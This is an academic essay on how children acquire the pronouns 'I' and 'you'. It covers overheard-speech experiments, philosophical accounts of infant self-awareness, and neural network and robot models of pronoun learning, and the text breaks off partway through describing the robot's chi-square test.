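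### Parents who point at each other

In *Children learn from speech not addressed to them*, Oshima-Takane (1988) tested the idea on 18 English-speaking children who were about to learn the pronouns. According to Moyer and colleagues, the children were between 16 and 23 months old at the start. Their parents played two games with them. In one, parents pointed to themselves and said "me", and in the other, they pointed to someone else and said "you". The child was supposed to join in by pointing to herself for "me" and to a parent for "you".

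In the addressee condition, the parents directed the words and the pointing only at the child. In the non-addressee condition, they also played the games with each other while the child watched. Some children in the non-addressee condition imitated their parents without errors, but no child in the addressee condition did.

Moyer and colleagues report that four out of seven children succeeded. Seven is fewer than half of the 18 children, so either the groups were unequal or the count leaves some children out. Chance alone would put all four successes in the non-addressee condition about one time in 24 if the groups had nine children each, and about one time in 87 if they had seven and eleven. The difference is probably real, but a couple of children behaving differently would have changed that conclusion.

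The experiment supports Oshima-Takane's limited conclusion that even children under two can attend to speech addressed to other people and learn from it. This is a difficulty for Wechsler, since these children were far too young to have the theory of mind he means. He could reply that the pointing, which rarely accompanies "you" in ordinary conversation, made mind-reading unnecessary. It showed the children whom each word referred to, so the experiment tested the second step of Oshima-Takane's account without testing the first.

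It is also hard to say what the successful children had learned. Moyer and colleagues object that a child had to guess what response the adults wanted. She might have understood the pronouns but not realised that it was her turn, and watching her parents take turns would have helped her to work out the game. She could also have succeeded without understanding the pronouns, by copying her father as he put a hand to his chest and said "me". Copying can't be the whole explanation, because the children in the addressee condition saw the same movement and none of them got everything right. Still, a correct "me" in this game is weak evidence that a child is knowingly referring to herself.

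The experiment also compared only two conditions, addressed speech and a combination of addressed and overheard speech, and only the combination worked. It did not test overheard speech alone.

### First-born and second-born children

A second-born child often hears her parents call her older brother "you". If overheard speech matters outside the laboratory, she should learn the pronouns earlier than he did. Oshima-Takane, E. Goodz and J. L. Derevensky tested this prediction in 1996 by studying 32 children from English-speaking families at 21 and 24 months.

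Oshima-Takane's 1999 message to other researchers, *first child versus later children*, reports that the second-born children learned to use words such as "I" and "you" correctly at a younger age than the first-born children did. The two groups did not differ significantly in general language development at either age. She concludes that overhearing parents talk with older siblings is crucial for learning what "you" means. *Learning Words through Overhearing*, by Akhtar, Jipson and Callanan, reports that in the study's conversations among mother, older child and younger child, the younger child heard more pronouns in overheard speech than in speech directed to her.

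Second-born children do not seem to learn to talk faster in general, so their advantage in pronouns needs a more specific explanation. *Analyzing the effect of sibling number on input and output* (Laing, 2024) cites a 1994 study in which parents of 30-month-olds with older siblings reported smaller vocabularies, fewer word combinations and shorter utterances than parents of children without siblings. Some studies also find that children with older siblings hear less speech aimed at them.

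Overheard speech may well explain why second-born children learn these pronouns early, but there are other possible explanations. *Linguistic environment of secondborn children* (Oshima-Takane and Robbins, 2003) reports that second-born children hear different kinds of speech from first-born children, so overheard pronouns are only part of the difference. Laing notes that later-born children may also have stronger social and communicative skills. If a girl with an older brother gets more practice working out what other people want, Wechsler's theory also predicts that she will learn the pronouns early. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to compare second-born children who overhear a lot of "you" with those who overhear little.

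### Learning other words by overhearing

Later experiments examined more generally whether small children can learn from conversations they are not part of. Akhtar and her co-authors tested 88 two-year-olds in three studies. In the first, an experimenter played a finding game with toys that had no familiar names. She named one of them in sentences such as "Let's find the toma", saying the new word nine times. Some children played the game with her. Others sat a few feet away while she ignored them and played it with another adult. When she later asked for the toma, the children who had only watched, aged about two and a half, picked the right toy as often as those who had played.

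Children of this age also learned new verbs equally well either way. Children of about 25 months learned the names of objects just as well by overhearing, but the results for verbs were less clear. Birth order made no difference, although the sample had more first-born than later-born children.

These children learned a noun, "toma", which refers to the same toy whoever is listening, so overhearing it teaches a child the same thing as being addressed. Overhearing "you", however, gives a child evidence that being addressed can't. The experiments therefore show that two-year-olds have the ability Oshima-Takane's account requires, but not that they use it to learn pronouns.

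Overhearing also works better in some settings than in others. Boderé and Jaspaert (2016), in *Six-year-olds' learning of novel words through addressed and overheard speech*, exposed 53 kindergarten children to a story containing twelve new words. Children who overheard an experimenter telling it to another adult learned as many words as children who heard it told to them. Children doing another task in the classroom, within earshot of the story, learned significantly fewer. If the same holds for younger children and for pronouns, being within earshot of other speakers won't be enough.

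Whom the speakers are addressing may also matter. Goodman, Rawal and Foushee (2026) report in *Socially Guided Observational Learning* that children learn more from overheard speech when the speaker is addressing their mothers. They suggest that close social partners attract a child's attention. If so, parents talking to each other at breakfast, or playing Oshima-Takane's pointing games, provide close to ideal conditions for learning pronouns.

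Evidence from everyday speech gives this argument less support. Moyer and colleagues mention a 2013 study by Weisleder and Fernald in which the amount of speech directed to children affected their vocabulary growth, but the amount they overheard did not. Adults in Mayan villages address small children much less than American parents do, yet the children say their first words at similar ages. However, researchers there have found no correlation between how much speech children overhear and how their language later develops.

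These results concern vocabulary and general development, so they don't refute an account of how children learn "you". Children can learn "spoon" from speech addressed to them, without overhearing it. But the results count against assuming that children absorb whatever adults say around them. For the account to work, children must follow particular exchanges closely enough to know who is speaking to whom.

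### Does a child need overheard speech?

Oshima-Takane and her co-authors say in their 1998 paper that a child needs to overhear speech to work out the correct pronoun rules without correction. One objection is that first-born children learn the pronouns too. If overheard speech were necessary, a girl who spends her days alone with one parent should keep calling herself "you".

One reply is that first-born children overhear less speech but still overhear some, because their parents talk to each other, to visitors and to people in shops. Evans and Demuth describe the difference as one of opportunity, since eldest and only children are less likely to take part in conversations among three people. The account then predicts that these children will learn more slowly and make more reversals on average, not that they will fail to learn. In 1992, Oshima-Takane described an only child who consistently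 called himself "you" but began to use the pronouns correctly at about the time of a trip abroad to visit relatives.

Slides from the Bergelson Lab at Harvard, *characterizing speech and around children across early development*, suggest that children may overhear roughly two-thirds of the adult speech around them. The children in the recordings had about five adults and three other children around them, and the adults divided their talk about equally between the child wearing the recorder, other children and other adults. These are averages, and an only child at home with one parent may overhear far less.

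Feedback can also lead a child to drop the reversed rule. If Lily says "You want juice" when she wants some, her father may answer "No, thanks" and leave the carton in the fridge. She can see that he took "you" to mean himself, even though he hasn't corrected her grammar.

Speech addressed to children may also be more helpful than the table suggests. Recordings of 11 first-born children and their parents in CHILDES, an archive of family conversations, show differences in how parents refer to themselves and their children. Some parents mixed pronouns with names for everyone, so that a mother was both "I" and "Mommy" and her child was both "you" and "Lily". Others mixed them only when referring to themselves, or used only "I" and "you". Children whose parents mixed them for everyone learned "I" and "you" more easily. The other children were more likely to introduce different words for themselves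 and other people on their own.

It is not obvious why the mixture helps. Hearing "Lily" as well as "you" is consistent with the reversed rule, since both words refer to the same girl. But she may wonder why she has two labels, which could lead her to notice what else changes when her parents switch between them. Names could also help with the first step, by making clear whom a parent is talking about. The comparison involved 11 children in three groups, and their parents chose their own ways of talking, so we can't tell from it which explanation is right or whether the mixture was the cause.

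First-born children may learn the rule later than their speech suggests. In *Pronoun reversals*, Dale and Crain-Thoreson (1993) found that early talkers who made no reversals tended to avoid pronouns, especially "you", so a lack of errors does not show that a child knows the rule. They also found few differences between children who reversed pronouns and those who did not, and they suggest that many reversals happen when a sentence is too demanding for a child who can otherwise switch roles. If that is right, some first-born children may make mistakes for reasons that have little to do with what they have overheard.

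These replies preserve the claim that overheard speech is necessary, but they make it hard to test, because almost all children overhear some speech and every child who speaks soon gets some reaction. A safer claim is that overheard speech is the most direct evidence for the rule for "you", and that children who hear more of it should learn the word sooner.

### Is overheard speech enough?

On Oshima-Takane's account, even a child who overhears plenty of conversation also needs prior knowledge of the kind PERSON, which lets the child treat the individuals in the conversations as things of the same sort. Oshima-Takane, Takane and Shultz (1999), in *The learning of first and second pronouns in English*, trained artificial neural networks on the pronouns and linked error-free learning to this knowledge, the amount of overheard speech and the number of speakers.

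The table shows why such knowledge could matter. It has no row in which "me" refers to Lily, and she could never get one by listening to other people. Everything she hears therefore fits the odd rule that "me" refers to whoever is speaking, unless the speaker is Lily.

Children usually extend a word to new cases without considering exceptions like this. A boy who has heard people call five animals "dog" will call a sixth one "dog" because it looks like the same sort of thing. Lily can extend "me" to herself in the same way if she already counts herself as the same sort of thing as her mother and father.

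Half of having a self-concept is counting oneself as one person among others. So anyone who says observation is enough seems to assume part of what their opponents say must come first. A defender could answer that this assumption is modest, because Lily may group herself with other people just by responding to her own actions and theirs in similar ways, long before she can think about what sort of thing she is.

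Oshima-Takane's account explains how a child could work out the rule by watching other people. It doesn't establish whether the child then applies the rule to herself by recognising that she is the one speaking or merely by habit, so it leaves open whether she needs the other half of a self-concept, thinking of oneself as oneself.

Oshima-Takane's claims are about the speech children need to hear. She does not argue that they can learn the pronouns without self-awareness, and if anything, she takes some awareness of self and others for granted. Psychologists once blamed pronoun reversal on a failure to tell oneself apart from other people. According to Evans and Demuth, she replied in 1992 that a child with that problem should also get proper names wrong. Typically developing children who reverse their pronouns show no sign of making that mistake.

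## Views on which a simpler self-awareness, or conversation itself, comes first

Bermúdez offers a possible account of the awareness that Oshima-Takane takes for granted. He argues that infants are aware of themselves through sight, bodily sensation, finding their way around and dealing with other people. None of this requires language or a self-concept, and he thinks it is enough for them to start learning "I". Other philosophers argue that a child becomes aware of herself through the people who look at her and talk to her.

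### Four sources of self-awareness in infants

Bermúdez's solution depends on what philosophers call nonconceptual content. A state has this kind of content if it represents things as being a certain way to a creature that lacks the concepts we would use to describe them. Brinck (2000), in *On José Luis Bermúdez’ The Paradox of Self-Consciousness*, gives the example of colour vision, which distinguishes more shades than concepts such as mauve or blue do. Infants likewise divide a scene into separate, bounded things without fully understanding what an object is.

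Meeks (2001) explains in *How Primitive is Self-Consciousness* that Bermúdez credits a creature with such states only when no fixed link between what it senses and what it does would explain its behaviour. If an animal flees from another on Monday and hunts it on Friday, the same sight has had two effects, so the animal was probably representing the situation differently each time.

Creatures learn about themselves, as well as their surroundings, through sight. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science mentions the way the scene streams outward as one moves forward, as well as clues to which visible things are parts of one's own body. For example, hands and feet never look smaller than a certain size. Lily can watch a ball shrink to a dot as it rolls away, but her hand never looks smaller than it does at arm's length. Gibson also thought that creatures see what their surroundings offer them,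 which he called affordances. If Lily sees a step as something to climb, she also sees something about her own legs.

Lily has bodily sensations only from her own limbs, so when she feels a leg bend, she can't be wrong about whose leg it is. Bermúdez adds that through such sensations we experience the body as a bounded object that responds to the will. Under a blanket, Lily can feel where her foot ends, and she can move it just by trying, whereas she has to push the blanket to move it.

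Sight and sensation tell Lily where she is now, but Bermúdez thinks a point of view must also last over time. He finds such a point of view in the ability to navigate. Suppose Lily leaves a ball behind the sofa and later crawls back to it from the other side of the room. In his view, she needs to recognise the place, remember it, and combine what she has seen from different positions into a single representation of the room. She also has to keep track of her position as she moves.

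So far, Lily is aware of herself only as a body in space. Bermúdez argues that to be aware of herself as having a mind, she needs other minds to contrast with her own. He rejects one familiar argument for this, that nobody understands a word like "sad" unless they can apply it to several people. He says someone could learn that the word applies generally by applying it to herself at different times.

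Bermúdez relies instead on how infants interact with their caregivers. Lily and her father look at a dog together, or build a tower. If she isn't sure about the dog, she may check her father's face and approach only if he is smiling, which psychologists call social referencing. Bermúdez thinks the best explanation of such behaviour is that she distinguishes herself from her father as someone who perceives, acts and has emotional reactions.

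### How these abilities could lead to "I"

Applied to Lily, Bermúdez's way out of the circle of acquisition, in which the word "I" and "I"-thoughts each require the other, has four steps:

1. Before she can talk, Lily is aware of her body, her position and the difference between herself and her father.
2. This awareness allows her to form an intention to refer to herself.
3. She learns that "I" refers to whoever produces it.
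4. She says "I" to carry out her intention, and the rule makes the word refer to her.

The circle disappears because she doesn't need the word or a self-concept to have the awareness she starts with. Observation can still play a large part, since she could learn the rule from overheard speech, as Oshima-Takane describes.

The hardest step to explain is how Lily comes to intend to refer to herself. When she holds up her arms, she wants her father to lift her, but she may not intend to refer to anybody. Bermúdez appeals to joint attention, in which two people attend to something together. A child who can get her father to look at a dog, and wants him to notice that she is directing his attention, may be able to direct it to herself in the same way.

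Brinck agrees that simpler forms of self-awareness come first, but thinks Bermúdez makes the step from these to mastering "I" look too easy. In her view, competence with "I" also involves a partly unspoken sense of belonging to a social world with norms and conventions. That may be true of adults, but it is less of a problem for an account of how children start using "I", because a two-year-old can use the word to ask for a spoon long before understanding what people owe one another.

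### Are these states about the infant herself?

A more basic doubt is whether any of this counts as *self*-awareness. Brinck objects that Bermúdez relies on Gibson's theory of perception, which has no place for the representations Bermúdez needs. According to Gibson, a creature picks up what its surroundings offer and acts on it without forming a representation that could be correct or incorrect. Brinck thinks Bermúdez could use another account of perception instead. She also doubts his evidence about social interaction, since some of the behaviour may be explainable without representations.

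Even if infants represent their surroundings, they might leave themselves out. *Self-Concernment without Self-Reference* (de Sá Pereira, 2016) discusses John Perry's story about the people of Z-land, who have never left home or spoken to outsiders. When they say "It is raining", whether they are right depends on the weather in Z-land, and they take umbrellas when it rains there. But they have no need to think about Z-land, because the weather they talk about is always the weather there. An infant's experience could be similar. Lily needs to see that the ball is near enough to grab, but since she is always the one grabbing, she doesn't need to represent who it is near.

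Bermúdez's main answer is that bodily sensation and the other sources carry information that is guaranteed to be about oneself. But the Z-landers' weather reports are equally guaranteed to be about Z-land, and that doesn't make them think about Z-land. So the guarantee can't be enough, and Bermúdez also needs to show that infants use the fact that the information is about them. His examples of navigation and social interaction are more promising than bodily sensation, because Lily's position changes as she navigates, and in social interaction she has other people to distinguish herself from.

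Meeks raises a separate problem for Bermúdez. Any state that represents something must be able to misrepresent it. Lily's feeling that her leg is bent could in principle be wrong because the leg is straight or because it is somebody else's. Bermúdez has to allow the first mistake and rule out the second, since he treats being unable to confuse oneself with another person as a mark of self-awareness. Meeks argues that a state can be wrong about the bending and still right about the person only if it has a separate part for each, as a sentence has a subject and a predicate, and nonconceptual states don't have that structure.

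Bermúdez thinks infants have "protobeliefs", whose parts they can recombine to a limited extent. Meeks replies that these parts look very much like concepts. Bermúdez denies that they are, because he thinks a creature with concepts must be able to give reasons for at least some of its judgements, which takes language. Meeks finds this requirement too strict. In experiments by the psychologist Susan Carey, four-year-olds concluded that a worm was more likely than a toy mechanical monkey to have a spleen. Bermúdez accepts that the children had the concepts they used, even though they probably couldn't have identified their reasons as reasons.

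Meeks suggests that Bermúdez could stop requiring immunity to this sort of mistake and rely instead on the fact that bodily sensations guide action directly. That would preserve nonconceptual content but weaken the case for self-awareness, since the Z-landers' reports also guide their actions. De Sá Pereira isn't persuaded that structure is a problem. People can misperceive an object's colour without mistaking which object they are looking at, and he sees no reason why this should require concepts. He thinks the real difficulty is that a sensation can't be immune to mistakes about whom it refers to if it doesn't refer to anyone.

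### The case for requiring a self-concept

de Sá Pereira defends the older view that self-consciousness requires a self-concept. He relies on a test for concepts from Gareth Evans, the Generality Constraint. Suppose someone has concepts *a* and *b* of two individuals, and concepts *F* and *G* of two properties. If these are really concepts, she can combine them freely:

*a* is *F*, *a* is *G*, *b* is *F*, *b* is *G*.

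If Lily has a self-concept and can think of people as hungry or sleepy, she should be able to think that she is hungry or that she is sleepy, and to think the same things about her father.

He uses the test to set up a dilemma about an animal that runs to a pond. If the evidence convinces us that the animal represents the pond as being to *its* left, the same evidence should convince us that it represents itself as thirsty and as running, and that it puts these together to decide where to go. It then has a simple self-concept, because it combines one representation of itself with several properties. If the evidence doesn't convince us, we should say only that the animal represents the pond as being to the left of *x*, where nothing in its mind fills in the *x*. This representation is true or false relative to the animal, but the animal isn't representing itself. The animal doesn't have nonconceptual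 self-awareness in either case.

The dilemma overlooks the possibility that an animal can combine a representation of itself with "thirsty" and "in danger" but not with everything else it can represent, and that it cannot apply "thirsty" to other animals. Such an animal would fail Evans's test, which requires free combination. Bermúdez can therefore accept that infants represent themselves and still deny that they have a self-concept, especially one that involves thinking of themselves as one person among others.

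Bermúdez and de Sá Pereira are closer than they seem, because Bermúdez holds that creatures without language cannot have concepts, which makes any self-awareness before speech nonconceptual by definition. De Sá Pereira rejects that principle and thinks animal studies support crediting some animals with self-concepts. But he also tries to break the circle with a kind of self-awareness that precedes language. He says an infant can learn the speaker rule because she can already represent herself, without words, as the one producing the sound. The two disagree about how flexible that representation has to be. De Sá Pereira accepts that evidence rather than philosophy will settle how much self-representation infants and animals have.

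Bermúdez has changed parts of his account. In *The philosophy of José Luis Bermúdez*, their introduction to a journal issue on his work, Simpson and Valente (2026) report that he now agrees with the philosopher Carlota Serrahima that his old account of how people ascribe bodily properties to themselves needs revising. It has to fit both his view that we never encounter the self in experience and the fact that we plainly do experience our bodies.

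Bermúdez also no longer explains particular uses of "I" by bodily sensation. Lily's father can't feel her legs, so her sensations can't be part of a thought that her "I" and his "you" both express. Bermúdez therefore appeals instead to the ability to locate oneself. That is a claim about understanding the word, and infants could still begin with bodily sensation. But his theory now relies more on Lily's sense of where she is than on her feeling of her own limbs.

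### Learning about oneself from other people

In Perry's story, visiting anthropologists then give the Z-landers mobile phones. When a Z-lander tells a caller abroad about the weather, "It is raining" is no longer enough, and he has to learn to say where. De Sá Pereira applies this to children. While Lily is merely hungry, she doesn't need to represent who is hungry. When she and her parents begin to tell each other how they feel, she has to mark whose hunger it is. Conversation could therefore give her a self-concept, or at least a reason to form one.

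In *Mind, Self, and Society*, published in 1934 from his lectures, the American philosopher George Herbert Mead had already argued that social life comes before the self. He held that people are not born with selves but acquire them by taking other people's attitudes towards themselves. Speech makes this possible because a speaker hears her own words much as her listener does. A child plays at being a parent or a shopkeeper and answers herself in the role. In organised games, she has to keep in mind what all the other players expect of her. Eventually she can see herself from the standpoint of her community as a whole, which Mead called the "generalized other".

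Mead's "self" is close to a self-concept, and he distinguished it from the experience of one's own body. So he could accept much of what Bermúdez says about infants.

In *Cogitor ergo sum*, Langfur makes the stronger claim that even the simplest self-awareness comes from a carer's attention. He reworks Descartes's "I think, therefore I am" into "I am thought of, therefore I am". At 15 weeks, infants tend to reach only for things within arm's length, which he takes to show that they are aware of themselves as bodies with a position. He argues that bodily sensation can't explain this awareness. Crossing your legs produces a distinctive feeling, but you can't learn from it that there is someone who feels it. He also argues that the changing view as one moves can't explain it, because infants need to move around by themselves to get the relevant information, and most don't do so until they are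 between 6 and 10 months old.

Newborns seem to be a counterexample. They turn towards a touch at the corner of the mouth as if to feed, but are much less likely to do so if the touch comes from their own hand. Langfur's explanation is that babies don't need a sense of self to ignore this touch, because it is familiar from the womb, where they often touch that part of the face and never get milk from it.

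Langfur's own explanation begins with the claim that infants are born able to perceive a person as attending. Suppose Lily is three months old and her father leans over her, looks into her eyes and talks. Attention is always attention to something, but Lily can't see anything her father is attending to. On Langfur's account, she therefore has an impression of an unseen target, and this is her first awareness of herself.

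Lily's body and feelings then become part of what her father is attending to. When she smiles and he smiles back, he is responding to a movement that she can feel, so she experiences the feeling as part of what he is attending to. When she kicks, he may say "uhuhuhuh" in the same rhythm. Langfur thinks this also prepares her to learn words such as "happy" and "in pain", which people apply to themselves by feeling and to others by observation, because she has the feeling while her father shows her that he can recognise it.

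Crawling changes Lily's relationship with her father. If she heads for a plug and he calls out, she can work out that he is attending to the plug as well as to her. She also finds out things about herself when he isn't watching, and begins to realise that he doesn't automatically know what she wants, which gives her a reason to learn to talk.

According to Langfur, language finally makes a child independent of her father's attention. To learn his phrases, she must say them back to him or to somebody else, and she can then easily begin saying them to herself. Langfur's example is Emily, whom researchers recorded at bedtime. Shortly before Emily turned two, her father told her as she wept that big kids don't cry. After he left, she repeated "Big kids like Emmy don't cry" in his voice, with variations. Langfur believes that such talk allows a child to both give and receive attention, so that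 she can remain securely aware of herself when she is alone.

### Can attention create self-awareness?

In *Metaphysical Self-identity without Epistemic Self-identification*, de Sá Pereira traces an old objection to accounts of this sort back to the German philosopher Johann Gottlieb Fichte. Suppose I become self-aware by reflecting and recognising that the person I am reflecting on is me. To recognise this, I must already know that I am the one reflecting. If I learn that by a further act of reflection, the same problem arises for that act, and so on without end.

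Langfur's account faces the same objection if Lily has to recognise that her father is attending to *her*. Langfur tries to avoid it by saying that at first she recognises only that her father is attending to something she can't see. But people often attend to things a baby can't see other than the baby herself. Langfur himself cites an experiment in which three-month-olds followed an adult's sideways glance even when its target wasn't yet in sight. He therefore still has to explain how Lily can tell that the target is herself and not, say, a toy behind her head.

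Langfur answers that Lily's father appears and disappears to the target, and that the smile she feels belongs to the target. This seems to assume what he needs to explain. If the feeling of crossed legs doesn't indicate who feels it, then the impression of an unseen target doesn't indicate that the person who has it is also the target. Langfur could say that Lily doesn't need to identify the target as herself, because she simply responds as the person addressed. But then Bermúdez can say that she doesn't need to identify the owner of her legs either, because she simply moves them.

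The evidence from infants doesn't settle the matter. In a 1985 experiment that Langfur cites, two-month-olds played with their mothers over a video link. When the researchers replaced the live picture with a recording from moments earlier, the babies smiled less and looked away more, evidently because their mothers' gestures no longer fitted their own. The psychologist György Gergely argued that babies might react to the lost connection itself, as they might if a mobile tied to one foot stopped moving when they kicked. Langfur replies that babies smile only half as much at a responsive person who doesn't make eye contact. This is good evidence that eye contact matters to babies, but not that it makes them aware of themselves.

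Langfur makes a better case that other people's attention *enriches* self-awareness. A baby who already feels herself kick can learn from her father's response that other people notice her kicking, and later that he has feelings like hers. That would help turn the awareness Bermúdez describes into a concept of oneself as one person among others.

### What each view predicts

The views place different abilities before and after a child's first knowing use of "I".

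| View | Before "I" | With "I" or later |
|---|---|---|
| Bermúdez | bodily awareness, navigation, joint attention and social referencing | a self-concept |
| de Sá Pereira | a wordless self-concept that the child can combine freely with her other concepts | thoughts about her own thoughts |
| Mead | bodily experience and simple exchanges with other people | a self-concept, which develops through talk, role play and games |
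| Langfur | awareness of being attended to by two or three months, then crawling, then joint attention | self-talk, then secure self-awareness when alone |

Only de Sá Pereira holds that a self-concept must come before the word, so he would have the most trouble explaining a child who knowingly calls herself "I" but can't yet think about herself in many different ways. Bermúdez and Langfur would have trouble explaining a child who knowingly calls herself "I" without ever having shared attention with anyone. Those two disagree most clearly about babies who get very little face-to-face attention. Langfur should expect such babies to be slow to develop even bodily self-awareness, such as a sense of what is within reach. Bermúdez would expect them to have trouble mainly with joint attention and what depends on it, including "I".

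## What networks and robots learned from observed conversation

Researchers can train one artificial neural network entirely on speech addressed to it and another entirely on speech between other people. They could not raise two children this way, so Oshima-Takane and her colleagues used networks to test her account. Roboticists at Yale later built a robot that learned "I" and "you" by watching two people pass a ball. Because designers must decide everything a network or robot starts with, we can also check whether any of it amounts to self-awareness.

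### Pronouns as arithmetic

A neural network consists of simple units joined by connections, each with an adjustable strength, or weight. In their 1998 study, Oshima-Takane and colleagues gave each network three input units, for the speaker, the addressee and the referent, meaning the person a pronoun picks out. Four output units stood for "me", "you", "she" and "he". Five people appeared in the conversations, and each had a number, positive for women and negative for men:

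| Father | Other man | Child | Other woman | Mother |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | −1 | 0 | +1 | +2 |

The researchers treated the child as a girl, but the number assigned to her didn't indicate her gender, so a network could learn to call her "she" only from examples.

When the mother talks to the father about herself, the inputs are 2, −2 and 2, and the right output is "me". The researchers write the correct use of "me" as a function of the speaker's number *S* and the referent's number *R*:

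me = sigmoid(−*c*[(*S* − *R*)² − 0.125])

The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)), turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and *c* is a large constant such as 5,000. In the mother's case, *S* − *R* is 0, so the square bracket is −0.125. The sigmoid of 625 is almost exactly 1, so "me" is right. If she is talking about the father, *S* − *R* is 4 and the bracket is 15.875. The sigmoid of −79,375 is almost exactly 0. For "you", the addressee's number replaces the speaker's.

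The networks did not contain this formula. They received examples, and a learning program adjusted their weights until the outputs were close to the right pronouns. But a network with only inputs and outputs can't learn the rule, because all it can do is multiply each input by a weight and add up the results. Four cases with the mother and father are enough to defeat it:

| Speaker | Addressee | Referent | Right word |
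|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −2 | 2 | "me" |
| −2 | 2 | −2 | "me" |
| 2 | −2 | −2 | "you" |
| −2 | 2 | 2 | "you" |

In every column the two "me" rows add up to 0, and so do the two "you" rows. The "me" and "you" cases therefore have the same average score for any set of weights, and no cut-off can separate them. The network needs hidden units, which sit between the inputs and the outputs and can respond to combinations of inputs. The researchers used a program called cascade-correlation, which starts without hidden units and adds one whenever adjusting the weights stops helping.

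### What addressed and overheard speech taught the networks

Twenty networks learned only from speech addressed to the child, twenty only from speech between other people, and twenty from equal amounts of both. Oshima-Takane's 1988 experiment with children had no group like the second, which learned from overheard speech alone.

Training had three phases. In the first, other people said "me" and "you". The second added "he" and "she". The third added the child's own speech, and the program corrected the network whenever its output for the child was wrong. The table gives the average number of epochs (passes through the training examples) the networks needed in each phase.

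| Phase | Addressed speech only | Overheard speech only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Others say "me" and "you" | 96.8 | 266.8 | 243.9 |
| 2. Others also say "he" and "she" | 281.2 | 742.8 | 771.2 |
| 3. The child speaks too | 458.2 | 31.2 | 10.8 |

The networks trained on addressed speech finished the first phase fastest because they had learned an easier rule. Oshima-Takane and colleagues examined the networks' output for different combinations of people and found that, after the first phase, a network trained on addressed speech produced "you" whenever the referent was the child and "me" for anybody else. This reversed rule fitted everything Lily's parents said to her at breakfast.

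Adding "he" and "she" to the training only partly fixed the problem. The networks now produced "me" for other people only when those people were speaking. They still produced "you" for the child in almost every case except when she was the speaker, where they seemed to have stopped producing "you" without consistently producing anything else. They also produced "he" or "she" for people the child was addressing. The researchers point out that each round of training examples used "he" or "she" for other people twelve times and "me" only four times, so the networks may have been producing whichever label was more common for each person.

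When the child's own speech was introduced in the third phase, the networks trained on addressed speech needed major changes and added between two and five hidden units. The networks trained on overheard speech added none and only adjusted their weights, since they had already learned most of what they needed. After the first phase, they used one pronoun correctly but the other too broadly, for example by extending "you" to bystanders. Learning "he" and "she" in the second phase corrected this, as Oshima-Takane's account predicts.

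Overheard speech did not reduce the total amount of training. Across all phases, networks trained on addressed speech needed about 836 epochs, those trained on overheard speech 1,041, and those trained on both 1,026. The addressed-speech networks had an easier task, since they had fewer situations to master and never learned to use "she" for the child. The advantage of overheard speech was mainly timing. Networks that had it learned nearly everything before the child began to speak, while the others depended on having their mistakes corrected. This matters because a toddler can't count on someone to supply the right pronoun each time she gets one wrong.

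### From other people's speech to the child's own

One network trained on overheard speech and four trained on both kinds of speech needed no third phase. They produced the right pronoun in all 20 situations in which the child was speaking, although they had never received an example of one. They had not learned the odd rule for "me" that makes an exception when the child speaks.

These five networks are the study's best evidence that observation can be enough, because they learned the rule from other people's speech and extended it perfectly to a new speaker. The other 35 of the 40 networks that had overheard speech needed at least some training on the child's own speech, and the slowest took 127 epochs. Some of the 35 may have favoured the right word without producing it strongly enough to meet the program's criterion, since their averages in the third phase were so low.

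The child's number probably helped. The table shows where a network given only overheard speech received examples of "me" in the first two phases. A dash means the right word was a different pronoun.

| Speaker | About father (−2) | About man (−1) | About child (0) | About woman (+1) | About mother (+2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Father (−2) | "me" | – | – | – | – |
| Man (−1) | – | "me" | – | – | – |
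| Child (0) | ? | ? | ? | ? | ? |
| Woman (+1) | – | – | – | "me" | – |
| Mother (+2) | – | – | – | – | "me" |

The cases of "me" lie on a diagonal, with a gap in the middle for the child's own case. A network that has learned to respond along the diagonal has examples on both sides of the gap and only has to fill in what lies between them. If the researchers had numbered the child 3, the network would have had to extend the pattern beyond its last example, which networks generally do less reliably. Oshima-Takane and colleagues say their generalisation tests mostly involved points between training examples.

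But the middle position does not by itself reveal the correct pronoun. The child's column contains no "me", so a network that relied only on who the referent was would never produce "me" for her. To get her case right, it must have learned that "me" is used when the speaker and referent are the same person. The picture also suggests why more speakers should help, since each adds another "me" to the diagonal. Takane, Oshima-Takane and Shultz (1995), in *Network analyses*, found that a greater variety of overheard examples made learning easier.

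The researchers also used the single scale to give the network knowledge of the kind PERSON, which Oshima-Takane and colleagues linked to error-free learning in 1999. If each person had a separate input unit instead, the unit for "the child is speaking" would stay at zero throughout the first two phases. The program would never adjust that unit's connections, so they would still have their random starting weights when the child finally spoke, and nothing learned about the mother's "me" would carry over through them. On a single scale, the same connections serve all five people, so what the network learns about four of them affects its output for the fifth.

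The network represents the child as similar to other people only through nearby numbers on the same input. It doesn't represent the child as a person. Those who think observation is enough can fairly say that this is far less than a self-concept, but the researchers chose the numbers, and a real child has to come by the similarity some other way.

### A robot watching a game of catch

The networks received the referent of each pronoun as an input. Children have to work out the referents themselves, and so did Nico, a robot with a head, an arm and roughly the proportions of a one-year-old. In *A Robot That Uses Existing Vocabulary to Infer Non-Visual Word Meanings*, Gold and Scassellati (2007) had two people pass a yellow ball in front of Nico and say "I got the ball", "You got the ball" or "[Name] got the ball", using the other player's name. The players looked at each other when they said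 "you" and at the robot when they used a name.

Nico's software already had meanings for "got" and "ball", together with a small grammar. When it received "I got the ball", it went through these steps:

1. It tried to interpret the sentence and failed, because it had no meaning for "I".
2. It interpreted the rest, which says that somebody has the ball.
3. It checked the camera image to see who had the ball, and took "I" to refer to that person on this occasion.
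4. It listed what was true of the person, such as being the speaker or standing on the left.
5. It added the result to its running counts for the word "I".

The robot needs the counts because one sentence can't show which fact about the person matters. Just noting what is happening whenever somebody says "I" wouldn't work either because, as Gold and Scassellati point out, every sentence has a speaker and an addressee, whether or not it contains a pronoun. The fact that someone is the speaker becomes informative only when the robot has worked out whom the word refers to and can check what distinguishes that person.

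The program chose between the candidate meanings using a chi-square test, which measures how far the counts differ from those expected by chance. For example, a set of twelve sentences might include four with "I", four with "you" and four with names, with each player getting the ball equally often.

| Fact about the person referred to | True with "I" (4 sentences) | True with other words (8 sentences) | Chi-square |
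|---|---|---|---|
| is speaking | 4 | 0 | 12 |
| is being spoken to | 0 | 4 | 3 |
| is on the left | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| has the ball | 4 | 8 | 0 |

The person referred to is the speaker in four of the twelve sentences. If that had nothing to do with the word, we would expect it to be true in a third of the "I" sentences, or 1.33 of them, but it is true in all four. For each cell of the comparison, the test computes

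(observed − expected)² / expected

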